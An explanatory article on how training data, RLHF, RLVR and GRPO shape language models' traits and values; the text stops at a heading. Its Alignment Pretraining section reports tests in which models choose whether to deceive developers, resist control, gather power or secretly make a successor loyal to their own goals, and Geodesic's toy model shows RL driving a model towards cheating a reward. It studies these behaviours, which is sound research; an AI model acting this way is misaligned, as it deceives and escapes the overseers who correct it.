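# How training data and rewards shape the general values and behaviour of AI models

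## How language models are trained and why tasks with checkable answers dominate

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions, write programs and carry out long tasks on a computer. Their behaviour comes from the text they learned to predict and the responses that received high scores in later training, rather than from rules written out one by one. In recent models, much of both the text and these responses is mathematics, science and code.

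Developers emphasise tasks with checkable answers partly because they are convenient to grade. A program can check whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests, but not whether advice to someone in grief was any good. But a model uses the same parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) for everything it does, so training on equations may also change how it talks to people, whether it admits that it does not know something, how it treats a partner in a negotiation, or whether it accepts correction from the people who run it. How far this happens is an open research question.

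### From raw text to an assistant

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The model works through trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code. At each position, the training procedure compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, then adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. It minimises the sum of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over the whole collection. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose data and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) are all public. It reports that making the base model took over 90% of the total computation.

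A base model given a question may continue the text rather than answer it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a base model that receives a question about the capital of France and extends the pattern with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

Midtraining continues the same text prediction on a much smaller and more selective set of documents. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, after nearly 6 trillion in pretraining, to strengthen code, mathematics and factual question answering. The team also included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for the next stage of training.

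In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with example responses and train the model to imitate the responses, using the same next-token rule. The model learns to answer prompts at this stage. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became a template for later models, used about 10,000 examples, according to Lambert. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of them generated by other models.

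In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The grader can be a program, a model trained on human preferences, or another language model acting as a judge. SFT trains the model to reproduce a particular text token by token, while RL works on whole responses and also teaches the model what to avoid. RL used to be a small final step in training. For DeepSeek R1, which popularised RL for reasoning in early 2025, everything after the base model took only about 5% of the computation, and Lambert reports that the share has been growing quickly since.

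In practice, developers repeat or reorder these stages, or train several specialist models and merge them. Training for Olmo 3's reasoning model, for example, includes direct preference optimisation between SFT and RL. In this extra step, the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a separate grader.

### Two sources of reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) suits open-ended tasks, meaning those with no single correct answer, such as advice, conversation or writing. People look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A reward model, usually itself an adapted language model with a single number as its output, learns from many such pairs to give the preferred response the higher score. RL then trains the language model against those scores. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, a controlled comparison of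 different rewards and prompts, write the objective in its standard form:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is the model's response, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. π is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses, and E is the average over prompts and responses. The second term penalises drift from π_ref, a reference model that is normally the model before RL began. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over responses the current model writes. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the trained model produces more responses that the reference model would rarely produce. β controls the size of the penalty. If β is 0.1, a response that is a thousand times more likely than under the reference model adds a penalty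 of 0.1 × ln 1000, or about 0.7 points, which is subtracted from its score.

The penalty is there because a reward model only approximates human judgement. If training optimises too strongly for the reward model's scores, they can keep rising while the responses get worse.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check:

r(x, y) = 1 if ans(y) ≡ a(x), and 0 otherwise

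Here ans(y) is the final answer that a program extracts from the response, a(x) is the reference answer, and ≡ means equivalence, so 1/2 and 0.5 count as the same. For code, a set of tests replaces the reference answer. This check works only for verifiable tasks, whose answers a program can check, whereas a reward model can score anything that resembles its training data. This check also covers much less of the response than a reward model does, since a correct answer earns 1 whether the working before it is careful and courteous or muddled.

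Many developers of reasoning models have also dropped the drift penalty. Lambert explains that their RL runs got longer, that a correctness check is less prone to over-optimisation than a reward model, and that a model can explore more freely without the penalty. This makes sense for mathematics, but it also means that nothing in the objective itself keeps the model's conduct close to what it learned before.

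### How GRPO compares responses

A reward of 1 is more informative on a problem the model nearly always fails than on one it nearly always solves. RL algorithms therefore work with the advantage, the difference between a response's reward and the expected reward. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has since become one of the most common RL methods for language models. GRPO takes less computation because it does not train a second network. Instead, it samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the expected reward.

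For right-or-wrong rewards, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the formula as

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where R_i is the reward of response number i. Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24 and the model writes four responses, which end in 408, 398, 418 and 428. Only 408 is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4, which comes to 0.433. The correct response gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The same arithmetic for other outcomes gives this:

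| Correct responses out of four | Advantage of each correct response | Advantage of each wrong response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | none in the group |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success within a group and strongly discourages a rare failure. A group whose members all succeed or all fail produces no update, so many teams first test the starting model on every problem and keep only those it solves, say, 20% to 80% of the time. Real groups are often larger than the four responses used here for easy arithmetic. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question.

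The update then raises or lowers the probability of each token in a response according to that response's advantage, A. To keep each step small, the algorithm computes the ratio ρ of a token's new probability to its old one, and maximises the smaller of ρ × A and the same product with ρ limited to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a successful response by more than a fifth brings no further gain. In the usual form of GRPO, every token in a response shares the same advantage, so the update gives opening pleasantries and expressions of confidence the same weight as the decisive line of algebra.

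### What counts as a value, and how to measure one

For these experiments, a model's values are the stable preferences its behaviour shows across situations, regardless of what happens inside it. A trait is a narrower pattern of behaviour that appears in a measurable share of responses. For example, a model that praises weak essays in 30 out of 100 replies has the trait of flattery at a rate of 30%. This starts to be evidence about the model's values when it also favours pleasing people over informing them in responses about medical questions, business plans and politics.

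Researchers measure a model's values and behaviour in several ways, and the results do not always agree. A scenario test describes a situation to the model and records what it does. For example, a model working as a software agent might discover a mistake in the tests for its own code that would let bad code through, and the researchers would see whether it reports the mistake. Benchmarks of moral judgement compare the model's verdicts on short written cases with people's verdicts. They are quick to run and easy to repeat, but a model can give the approved verdict on lying and still lie in a task. Economic games come closer to measuring how a model acts. In a dictator game the model divides a sum of money between itself and a stranger, and in a repeated prisoner's dilemma it chooses each round whether to cooperate with a partner or exploit them. The choices are easy to count, but the money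 is imaginary and the games are famous enough to appear many times in the training data. In an audit, an investigator, either a person or another model, questions the model at length to look for problems. An audit can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to write a test for, but it depends heavily on the investigator's skill, so two audits are hard to compare.

Developers' reports often include a simpler kind of test, which counts refusals. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, a large model with parameters that anyone can download. On the company's in-house safety tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Both figures matter, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the harmful requests. Refusal rates show which requests a model tends to refuse, but little about how it behaves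 when it refuses or complies.

### How large the technical share is

The emphasis is also visible in Beam's training data, because Reflection published the mixture. The table compares it with Olmo 3's and describes what each category contains, since the categories do not match exactly.

| | Beam | Olmo 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining tokens | 23.8 trillion | 5.9 trillion |
| Code | 35.5% (source files, notebooks, web pages about code) | 6.9% (GitHub files) |
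| Science and mathematics | 23.9% (PDFs and web pages) | 13.6% academic PDFs, 2.6% mathematics web pages, 0.9% research papers |
| Other web text | 35.0% English, 5.0% other languages | 76.1% (technical pages included) |
| Remainder | 0.65% | 0.04% (encyclopedic text) |

Code and STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) make up 59% of the text Beam trained on, but about 46% of the distinct text in the collection. The training share is higher partly because the model trained on the code 2.3 times on average and on the English web text only 1.5 times.

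Olmo 3 looks far less technical, at about 24% by the same count, but the gap is partly due to how the two teams classified web pages. Reflection moved pages about programming, science and mathematics into the technical categories. Ettinger and colleagues left most such pages in the web share, then strongly raised the weight of science, mathematics and software within it after searching for the mixture that did best on benchmarks. They also repeated some text, and GitHub code rose from 1.5% of the text they had collected to 6.9% of the text they used. Two models can't represent the whole industry, but they come from separate teams with different budgets, and both teams raised the share of technical text above its natural level.

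Later stages of training shift the balance further towards coding, mathematics and science. In the main part of Beam's midtraining, 45% of the tokens covered coding skills, 30% STEM subjects and 15% general knowledge. During its four-week RL run, the model made over 100 million attempts at nearly one million verifiable tasks. It trained only on mathematics, science and competitive programming for about a quarter of the run, and only on software engineering for another eighth. Two years earlier, Tülu 3, the project that coined the name RLVR, had used about 10,000 prompts.

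A developer can do a great deal of technical training and still train conduct directly. For Beam, Reflection trained a separate alignment expert, with its own SFT and RL, to handle harmful requests, attempts to trick the model and ordinary instructions. The company then merged it with the technical expert by distillation, in which a single student model learns to match the outputs of its teachers.

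### Why developers prefer tasks they can check

Cost is the most obvious reason tasks with checkable answers dominate. A program that compares two numbers costs almost nothing to run and can run a hundred million times. Yin and colleagues note that a rule can easily verify a mathematical answer, whereas human preferences are expensive to collect at scale. Lambert puts a serious budget for preference data at somewhere between $100,000 and $1 million, more than many open projects can afford.

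Consistency probably matters as much. Two people may disagree about which of two letters of condolence is better, and either may change their mind a week later. Reflection wanted tasks with "zero noise in their rewards", so that the same answer would always earn the same reward. This took work even in science. When the reference answer was 3.5 m/s, the judge models that graded science questions were inconsistent about accepting 3.51 m/s or 351 cm/s, and a student model could lose a mark for taking gravity as 9.8 m/s² instead of 9.81. The team rewrote such questions to specify the units, precision and constants. Tasks that an agent carries out in a computer's command line had to pass a stricter test. The reference solution had to score 1 in all five attempts, and a script that did nothing had to score 0 every time. Fewer than one million of the several million candidate tasks of all kinds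 survived the filtering. The grading takes little effort to run, but making it reliable takes work, and even then a model may find a way to pass the check without doing the task, which is called reward hacking.

A reliable check also lets developers use more computation in training. Training against a reward model tends to go wrong if it continues too long. With checkable answers, Lambert observes, a model can go over the same problems hundreds or thousands of times and keep improving. Reflection found no sign of a plateau on its evaluation suite as it added RL computation. This gives companies a strong reason to devote more of their processors to training on checkable tasks.

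Developers can also tell more easily whether training worked when answers are checkable. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, the earlier Olmo 2 Instruct scored 4.6% and Olmo 3.1 Think, a model of the same size, scored 80.6%. The whole training recipe changed between the two, so the gain can't all be attributed to RL, but the newer model is clearly better at competition mathematics. On AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation in which a judge model chooses between responses, the score rose from 38.0 to 69.1. That gain is also large, but its meaning depends on the judge model's preferences. A team that uses benchmarks to guide its work will therefore find it easier to aim for improvements in mathematics and code.

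Customer demand also favours tasks with checkable answers. Lambert thinks reasoning models achieved much of their commercial success when they became coding agents, which work through a software task over many steps with little supervision. This is one practitioner's judgement, but it fits what companies choose to build. Reflection, for example, designed Beam specifically for coding, reasoning and agentic work.

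All of these reasons rest on the expectation that the training will carry over to other work, so that a model which has learned to check its algebra will also be more careful with a contract or a diagnosis. The first question is which skills do carry over from checkable tasks to open-ended ones. The second is what the model loses in training, whether in conversation, cooperation or readiness to admit uncertainty. The third is which unwanted traits it learns from the grading itself, which may depend a good deal on whether the tasks really tested skill or allowed the model to cheat.

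## How the pretraining mixture shapes behaviour

A pretraining mixture is a list of text sources, such as legal blogs, Python files and algebra textbooks, each with a weight that sets how often the model trains on it. A full-size run can occupy thousands of processors for weeks, so developers can't try many mixtures at full size. Instead, they test changes on small models and extrapolate to larger ones.

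### Choosing a mixture by prediction loss

Reflection tested every change to Beam's mixture on a ladder of smaller models, from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters (those that take part in processing any one token). Beam itself has 23 billion. For the existing mixture, the team fitted a curve relating computation to loss, which is the average error in predicting held-out text:

L(C) = aC^b + c

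C is the computation spent on training, L is the loss, and c is the floor that the loss approaches. The exponent b is negative, so loss falls as computation grows. The compute efficiency of a new mixture is the computation the old mixture would have needed to reach the same loss, estimated from the curve, divided by the computation the new one used. For example, Reflection's web-page quality classifier scored 1.35 against a widely used open one, so a model trained on the open classifier's selection would have needed 35% more computation to predict general web text equally well.

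The team treated differences under 5% as noise. It kept a change if efficiency rose reliably across the ladder, training stayed stable and scores on downstream tests did not fall. The held-out text was code and web pages. Beam would train on some sources several times, whereas a small model on a short run would train on each document only once, which makes scarce, high-quality sources look better than they are. Reflection therefore shrank the pool of documents along with the model, so that every model in the ladder repeated its data about as often as Beam would.

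Nothing in this procedure measures values. Loss is an average over tokens, and a story in which a machine deceives its owner may be just as easy to predict as one in which it admits a mistake. If a team replaced one kind of story with the other in 1% of its documents, the loss on held-out code and web pages would probably change by far less than the 5% that counts as a real difference. Downstream tests could detect a change in behaviour, but at this stage they usually measure knowledge and reasoning.

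Those tests can miss changes even in closely related properties. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models of 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures and compared their accuracy with their confidence, meaning the probability a model assigns to the answer it picks. Selecting strictly for educational web pages preserved or improved accuracy on science questions, but the models' confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right, which a team measuring only accuracy would have missed.

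The quality classifier comes closest to an editorial judgement. A language model with a handwritten prompt labelled several hundred thousand pages, and a small classifier learned to predict those labels. Reflection then kept the 45% of its English web text that the classifier ranked highest and repeated the top pages about twice. This surely affects whose writing the model imitates, though one can't tell how from the loss.

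### Filters that discard technical pages

Most web text is advertising, boilerplate or spam, and developers remove it with simple rules on features such as document length and word length. Many use rules modelled on those for MassiveWeb, an earlier web collection. A page of equations or code can easily fail these rules because it does not look like ordinary prose. Reflection tested the standard thresholds on its finished mathematics, code and science web data and found that they would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in each category. The total was about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 13% of all the distinct text in Beam's mixture.

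Reflection avoided this by sorting pages first. Three classifiers scored each page for mathematics, code and other STEM content, and pages that met none of the thresholds went into a general pool. The team then searched for filters suited to each pool and manually inspected what each candidate filter would delete before adopting it. Non-English pages went through a separate process.

| Web pages | Tokens after removing duplicates | Tokens after all filters | Share kept |
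| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 0.55 trillion | 0.30 trillion | 55% |
| Code | 1.17 trillion | 0.46 trillion | 39% |
| Other STEM | 3.99 trillion | 2.29 trillion | 57% |
| General English | 46.96 trillion | 6.69 trillion | 14% |

Filtering raised the share of technical pages in this pool from 11% to 31%. Much of Beam's technical emphasis therefore comes from decisions about which pages count as junk, which are made before anyone sets the mixture weights.

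Careful extraction also improves skills outside the target subject. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) describes a collection of mathematical web pages whose pipeline preserves code snippets, which earlier pipelines often mangled. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with it for 300 billion tokens scored 44.2 on MATH, a set of competition problems, 9.6 points more than with a rival collection. The model's programming also improved. Nobody had selected the pages for code, but about 4.3 million of the samples contained it.

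### Experiments that varied the share of code

Developers have long suspected that training on code improves a model's general reasoning. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known early test of this in *To Code, or Not to Code?* (first released in 2024). They trained six models of 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each, with code making up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% of the data. Performance on natural-language reasoning peaked at 25% code, where it was 3.4% higher than with no code. It held up until 75% and fell sharply beyond that. World knowledge declined as the share of code rose, by 3.4% at 25% code and by 31% at 75%.

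The same team also compared responses to 200 open-ended prompts that had nothing to do with programming. A judge model preferred responses from models trained partly on code to those from a text-only model by 6.6 points. Of the results on the share of code in training data, this one comes closest to measuring behaviour, but it reflects only one judge's general preference between the outputs of very small models.

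A larger share of code leaves less room for prose, so a loss of knowledge might come from the missing prose. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2024) separated the effect of adding code from the effect of removing prose. One set of runs held the total amount of text fixed, and another held the prose fixed at 132 billion tokens and added code on top. In both sets, code helped with arithmetic and with translating sentences into logical notation, but it hurt general knowledge and several linguistic tasks, so the missing prose can't be the whole explanation. Code also made the models worse at working out what a speaker means from an indirect reply. For example, if someone is asked whether they are afraid and answers that sharks never attack anybody, the model has to infer that the answer is no. That skill matters in conversation,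 but these models had only 374 million parameters, and the study did not test whether later training repairs the damage.

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (*What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, 2026) dispute the idea that code itself improves reasoning. They built a corpus of 10 trillion tokens and counted only programs stripped of comments and explanations as code. They put notebooks, tutorials and other documents that mix code with prose in a separate category, which they kept in the training data throughout. With the total amount of training data fixed, including pure code lowered scores on mathematical benchmarks by 14.38% overall. Including mathematical data raised scores in competitive programming by up to 37.11% but lowered scores in reasoning about code by up to 17.30%.

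These results conflict less than they seem to. Earlier experiments counted commented programs as code, and Petty and colleagues had already suspected that pairing programs with descriptions of what they do might be what helps. Zhao and colleagues reach a similar view, that worked reasoning in a mixture of words, symbols and code accounts for most of the benefit. Their 14% figure needs some care, though, because they replaced the code they removed with more of everything else, including mathematics. The comparison model was therefore also trained on more of what the benchmarks tested.

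All of these experiments measured skills. No published experiment seems to have raised the share of mathematics or code, held the rest of training fixed and then measured honesty, cooperation, moral judgement or any other value. Claims that a large share of code makes a model colder or more truthful are therefore guesses.

### Documents about how AI behaves

The evidence is much better for the effects of another part of the mixture, text about AI itself. The web contains many stories in which machines deceive people and seize power, as well as technical papers on how this might happen. A model that learns from such text how an "AI" behaves might behave the same way when someone tells it that it is one. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, at about $35,000 each.

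The team trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens in midtraining. One model used the ordinary data. For another, the team replaced documents that mentioned AI, or that described intelligent machines and other non-human minds unfavourably, with other pages. The replaced documents made up about 9% of the pretraining text. Two more models used the ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, written by other language models as news articles, research papers, lectures and fiction. One model's synthetic documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, while the other's showed AI systems considering the bad option and choosing the good one.

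The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with two actions to choose from. In one scenario, the model must design its successor and can either build in the goals its developers specified or secretly make the successor loyal to the model's own goals. The misalignment rate is the share of scenarios in which the model picks the action that deceives people, resists control or gathers power. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 scenarios. The team kept the other 1,503, drawn from textbooks, out of the documents to see whether any effect carried over to scenarios the documents didn't cover.

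The team then gave all the models the same further training, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then with direct preference optimisation on about 270,000 pairs of responses. It also trained variants that saw the synthetic documents only in midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens at the very end. The table gives misalignment rates on the scenarios the documents covered. For the last column, the team used an instruction to tell the model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

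| Pretraining data | Base model | After further training | With the instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Bad examples throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Bad examples in midtraining | 67.2% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| Bad examples at the end | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |
| Good examples throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
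| Good examples in midtraining | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Good examples at the end | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

Good examples had a very large effect, which carried over to the textbook scenarios, where the base model's rate fell from 40% to 6%. After further training, the rate was 29% for the ordinary model and 10% for the model trained with good examples throughout. Half a billion tokens of good examples at the end of training changed the base model more than five billion spread over the whole of training.

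In the third row, bad examples throughout pretraining made the base model slightly worse, yet after further training it behaved better than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clear representation of bad behaviour is easier to train away from it. But the same documents had the opposite effect when they came late, and the researchers say they have no clear explanation.

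It is debatable how much these results reveal about the models' values. The models picked one of two letters and never had to act, and the documents discussed the same kinds of situation as the test. Stories about kind and steadfast AI companions, set in less similar situations, worked much worse. Scores on general personality tests barely changed. The models seem to have learned a fairly specific expectation about what an AI does when power or deception is at stake, which is valuable but narrower than good character.

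The team's comparison with existing models raises another doubt, because it suggests that these documents might add less to a stronger training recipe. The 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 2 and Olmo 3, trained without any of the documents, scored 17.3% and 15.2% without the instruction and 7.7% and 13.3% with it. These scores are close to those of the models with good examples. But the Olmo models had far more pretraining and a fuller set of later stages, so their scores don't show that the documents are redundant.

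Training on the good examples also lowered average scores on seven skill benchmarks, from 49% to between 45% and 47%. A team following Reflection's rule of rejecting changes that hurt downstream test scores might well have discarded the mixture that improved conduct most.

### Removing harmful text

Developers can try to make a model safer by deleting bad material before training, as Reflection did when it filtered harmful content and personal information out of Beam's pretraining data. The table shows that deletion has limits, at least for text about AI. Removing that text cut the base model's misalignment rate by 14 points, but after further training the model was only 4 points better than the ordinary one. On personality questions, the base model without text about AI showed more manipulative and callous tendencies than the ordinary base model. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a lack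 of knowledge, since the model's answers were close to random.

Maini and colleagues (2025) and Li and colleagues (2025) found that including some toxic text in pretraining makes the final model safer, because a model has to recognise toxicity before later training can teach it to avoid toxicity. Deleting text from the pretraining data works better when the aim is to withhold knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) used deletion to leave models deeply ignorant of chosen technical topics. A developer might reasonably remove instructions for making a weapon while keeping accounts of cruelty that make clear what is wrong with it.

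None of these experiments varied the political content of the pretraining text, so they can't show how far the text's political balance carries over into a model's answers.

### Does the model's condition before RL matter most?

Geodesic, the research group that ran the alignment-pretraining experiments, argues that RL strengthens habits a model already has, so small differences just before heavy RL begins can become large ones later. It calls the model at this point, after pretraining, midtraining and initial fine-tuning, the pre-RL alignment checkpoint.

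The group illustrates this with a toy model that chooses among a few behaviours. Each behaviour i has a score θ_i, and a higher score makes it more probable. An RL update changes the score in proportion to

p_i × (r_i − r̄)

where p_i is the probability of the behaviour and r_i − r̄ is its advantage. Suppose a coding model solves a task carefully 20% of the time, solves it carelessly 10% of the time and fails otherwise, and that both kinds of solution earn 1. The average reward is 0.3, so each solution is 0.7 better than average. But the careful one's score rises by 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 and the careless one's by only 0.07. With a step size of 1, the odds between them go from 2 to 1 to about 2.15 to 1 in a single update. The gap keeps widening for as long as the model sometimes fails, although the reward never favoured care.

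The same arithmetic applies to motives. A model might complete its tasks because it is disposed to help the user or to get a high score. If both motives lead to the same actions in training, they receive the same reward, and whichever was more common at the start becomes more common still. Geodesic simulated three training runs that differed only in how common each motive was at the start. The runs had identical training curves, but only the one that began with more of the helpful motive behaved well in new situations.

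A second simulation shows where the argument stops working. The starting point can decide between behaviours that earn equal reward, but it only delays a behaviour that earns more. In this simulation, honest attempts succeed 80% of the time and earn 0.8 on average, while cheating always works and earns 1. If cheating is rare at the start, the model learns the honest method first. Once it cheats in only one attempt in a thousand, the score for cheating rises by just 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002 per update. The model can therefore look stable for a long time, but with enough updates it switches to cheating. In the idealised version of the toy model, it always ends up with whatever earns most. Training on small samples can also hit on the cheat early by chance, even from a good start.

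Geodesic stresses that results from toy models are not proof about language models, and the evidence from real ones is mixed. Ji and colleagues (2025) support the argument, finding that models tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining and that this tendency grows with size. But when Tice's models all received the same modest amount of further training, without any RL, the spread in their misalignment rates shrank from 73 percentage points to 33, and the model that had started at 0.9% rose to 15.2%. Fan and colleagues also found that patterns of confidence from pretraining survived fine-tuning less well in the larger of their two models (an average correlation of 0.41, against 0.66 in the smaller), though both were tiny.

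Heavy RL can produce new ways of working. Reflection reports that Beam learned to browse the web, use tools and break problems into parts during its four-week run. But its midtraining data already included examples of the last two, so RL may have amplified those two habits rather than created them, much as Geodesic would predict.

The evidence therefore does not establish that the model's condition before RL matters *most*. Tice and colleagues did not try RLVR, but they have released their models, so another team could give each one the same long RL run on mathematics and code and measure how much of the difference between them remains.

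## How reinforcement learning makes some traits more common

Earlier training sets how common each of a model's habits is when RL begins, and RL then changes those frequencies. Recent industry reports have concluded that most safety-relevant behaviour is already in place after supervised fine-tuning. When Reflection trained Beam's alignment expert, it found that the fine-tuned checkpoint helped predict later behaviour, but that RL could dramatically change how often a behaviour occurred. The team therefore looked for a way to forecast the change.

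### How a trait spreads when the reward does not measure it

Suppose a model is learning to solve physics problems, and a program checks only the final answer. About 20% of the model's responses are blunt, with no caveats or admissions of doubt. The blunt responses are right 70% of the time and the others 50%, perhaps because the model picked up the blunt style from textbooks in its pretraining data and reproduces their careful working along with their tone. In a group of responses to the same problem, a blunt one is therefore more likely to score above average. The GRPO update raises the probability of every token in an above-average response, including the tokens that make it blunt. Over many updates the model becomes blunter, even though the reward never depended on bluntness itself.

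Reinforcement learning (RL) can make a trait more common only if the trait already occurs in some responses, because RL reinforces what the model actually writes. GRPO compares a group of responses to the same problem, so others in the group must lack the trait. If every response is blunt, for example, there is no difference in bluntness to reinforce. The responses with the trait must also score higher on average than the rest. The update is the same whether the trait causes the higher score or just accompanies it. But a trait gains nothing from merely being more common on easy problems, because GRPO doesn't compare responses across problems.

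Reflection wanted Beam to decline factual questions it could not answer, but the model rarely declined, so RL had almost nothing to reinforce. The team first fine-tuned it on examples in which about two thirds of the responses declined and one third gave correct answers. It then sampled 16 responses to each candidate question and discarded the questions on which all 16 earned the same reward, because a question teaches a model to decline only if some of its responses decline and others are wrong.

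### An equation for the spread of a trait

Reflection's forecasting method comes from population genetics. Let π be the share of responses that show a trait (not the model, as in the RLHF objective). The trait's log-odds are L = ln(π / (1 − π)), which is 0 when half the responses show the trait and about −4.6 when 1% do. The trait's advantage, g, is the average score of responses that show it minus the average score of the rest, divided by the standard deviation of scores within a group. For the blunt responses, the difference is 0.2 and the standard deviation is about 0.5, so g is about 0.4.

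Each batch of training changes the log-weight of a behaviour, the number that determines its probability relative to the alternatives, by

Δθ = κη · π · Ā

where Ā is the mean advantage of the responses that show the behaviour, and κη is a constant that reflects how fast the training recipe learns. The factor π is there because a behaviour that appears in more responses receives more updates.

GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so the advantages of all responses average to zero. If the responses with the trait score g higher than the rest, their mean advantage must be (1 − π)g, and the mean advantage of the rest must be −πg. Substituting these values, the log-weight of showing the trait rises by κηgπ(1 − π). The log-weight of not showing it, which has a share of 1 − π, falls by the same amount. The log-odds are the difference between the two log-weights, so they change by twice as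 much:

dL/dt ≈ 2κηgπ(1 − π)

Here t is the number of batches. A trait with a positive g becomes more common, one with a negative g becomes less common, and one with a g near zero keeps about the share it had after fine-tuning.

With equal g, the log-odds of a trait at 20% of responses grow about 16 times as fast as those of a trait at 1% (0.2 × 0.8 / (0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 16). The table shows how long a trait takes to reach half of all responses if 2κηg stays at 0.1, an arbitrary value that keeps the arithmetic simple.

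| Starting share | Growth in log-odds in the first batch | Batches to reach 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.0001 | about 10,100 |
| 1% | 0.001 | about 1,080 |
| 5% | 0.005 | about 250 |
| 20% | 0.016 | about 65 |

A trait that starts out more common therefore spreads faster. After 65 batches, the trait that started at 20% appears in half of all responses, while an equally useful trait that started at 1% has reached only 1.07%. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this "rich-get-richer dynamics". The same effect explains why careful solutions pulled ahead of careless ones in Geodesic's example, even though both earned the same reward.

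The same factor makes unwanted traits hard to remove completely. If 2κηg is −0.1 instead, RL needs about 1,020 batches to reduce a trait from 20% to 1%, and another 9,000 or so to reduce it from 1% to 0.1%. A rare trait appears in few training responses, so the grader can seldom penalise it.

Beam's equation is related to the replicator equation, which biologists first used to track gene variants across generations. Börgers and Sarin, and Sato and Crutchfield, showed that the replicator equation also describes agents that learn by trial and error. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) summarises this history. In the standard replicator equation, the logarithm of a type's share grows at a rate equal to its fitness minus the average fitness, so the log-odds between two types grow at the same speed however rare one of them is. Beam's equation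 has an extra factor of π(1 − π), so rarity holds back a trait in RL more than a gene in a population.

### How well the forecasts worked

To make a forecast, Reflection measured a trait's share and advantage on the fine-tuned model, using a few dozen groups of scored responses. It fitted κη on one completed run and reused that value for other runs.

The large test of this method concerned rewards rather than individual traits. When the team applied the same update to the reward itself, it obtained

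dR/dt = κησ_R

where R is the average reward and σ_R is the standard deviation of rewards within a group. If some responses are much better than others, RL can shift the model towards the better ones. As the responses become equally good, progress slows and then stops.

Reflection compared this equation with a simpler predictor, the pass@k ceiling, which is the reward a model would get if only the best of its k attempts at each task counted. The ceiling indicates roughly how far RL could raise the average reward by making the model produce its existing good responses more reliably. Across 318 training runs, the equation's forecasts had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains in the separate components of the reward, compared with 0.46 for the ceiling alone. These correlations mean that the equation accounts for about 62% of the variation in gains and the ceiling for about 21%.

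That is impressive for a formula with one fitted constant. But all the runs came from one company and probably shared much of their data and code, so the fit may be worse elsewhere. Even a good forecast of how much the reward will rise doesn't identify which habits will become more common with it.

For habits, the team used the log-odds equation to forecast how often graders would detect particular misbehaviours. With the same κη and measurements from before RL, the equation predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common under different reward functions. Reflection then used such forecasts to design filters and reward changes that suppressed rigidly templated responses and unnecessary formatting. A grader can easily see these faults of style. Deception would be harder to forecast this way, because a grader that misses it can't measure its share or its advantage.

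Another result from Beam's training suggests that a model's score before RL is not enough to predict how fast it will improve during RL. Reflection rewrote the reasoning in its example conversations to be more concise and less formulaic. The model fine-tuned on the new versions scored the same for conversational quality as the earlier one, but it improved much faster under the same RL recipe, which surprised the team. A wider spread of scores within each group would explain the difference, though that is a guess.

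### Why varied training may favour general strategies

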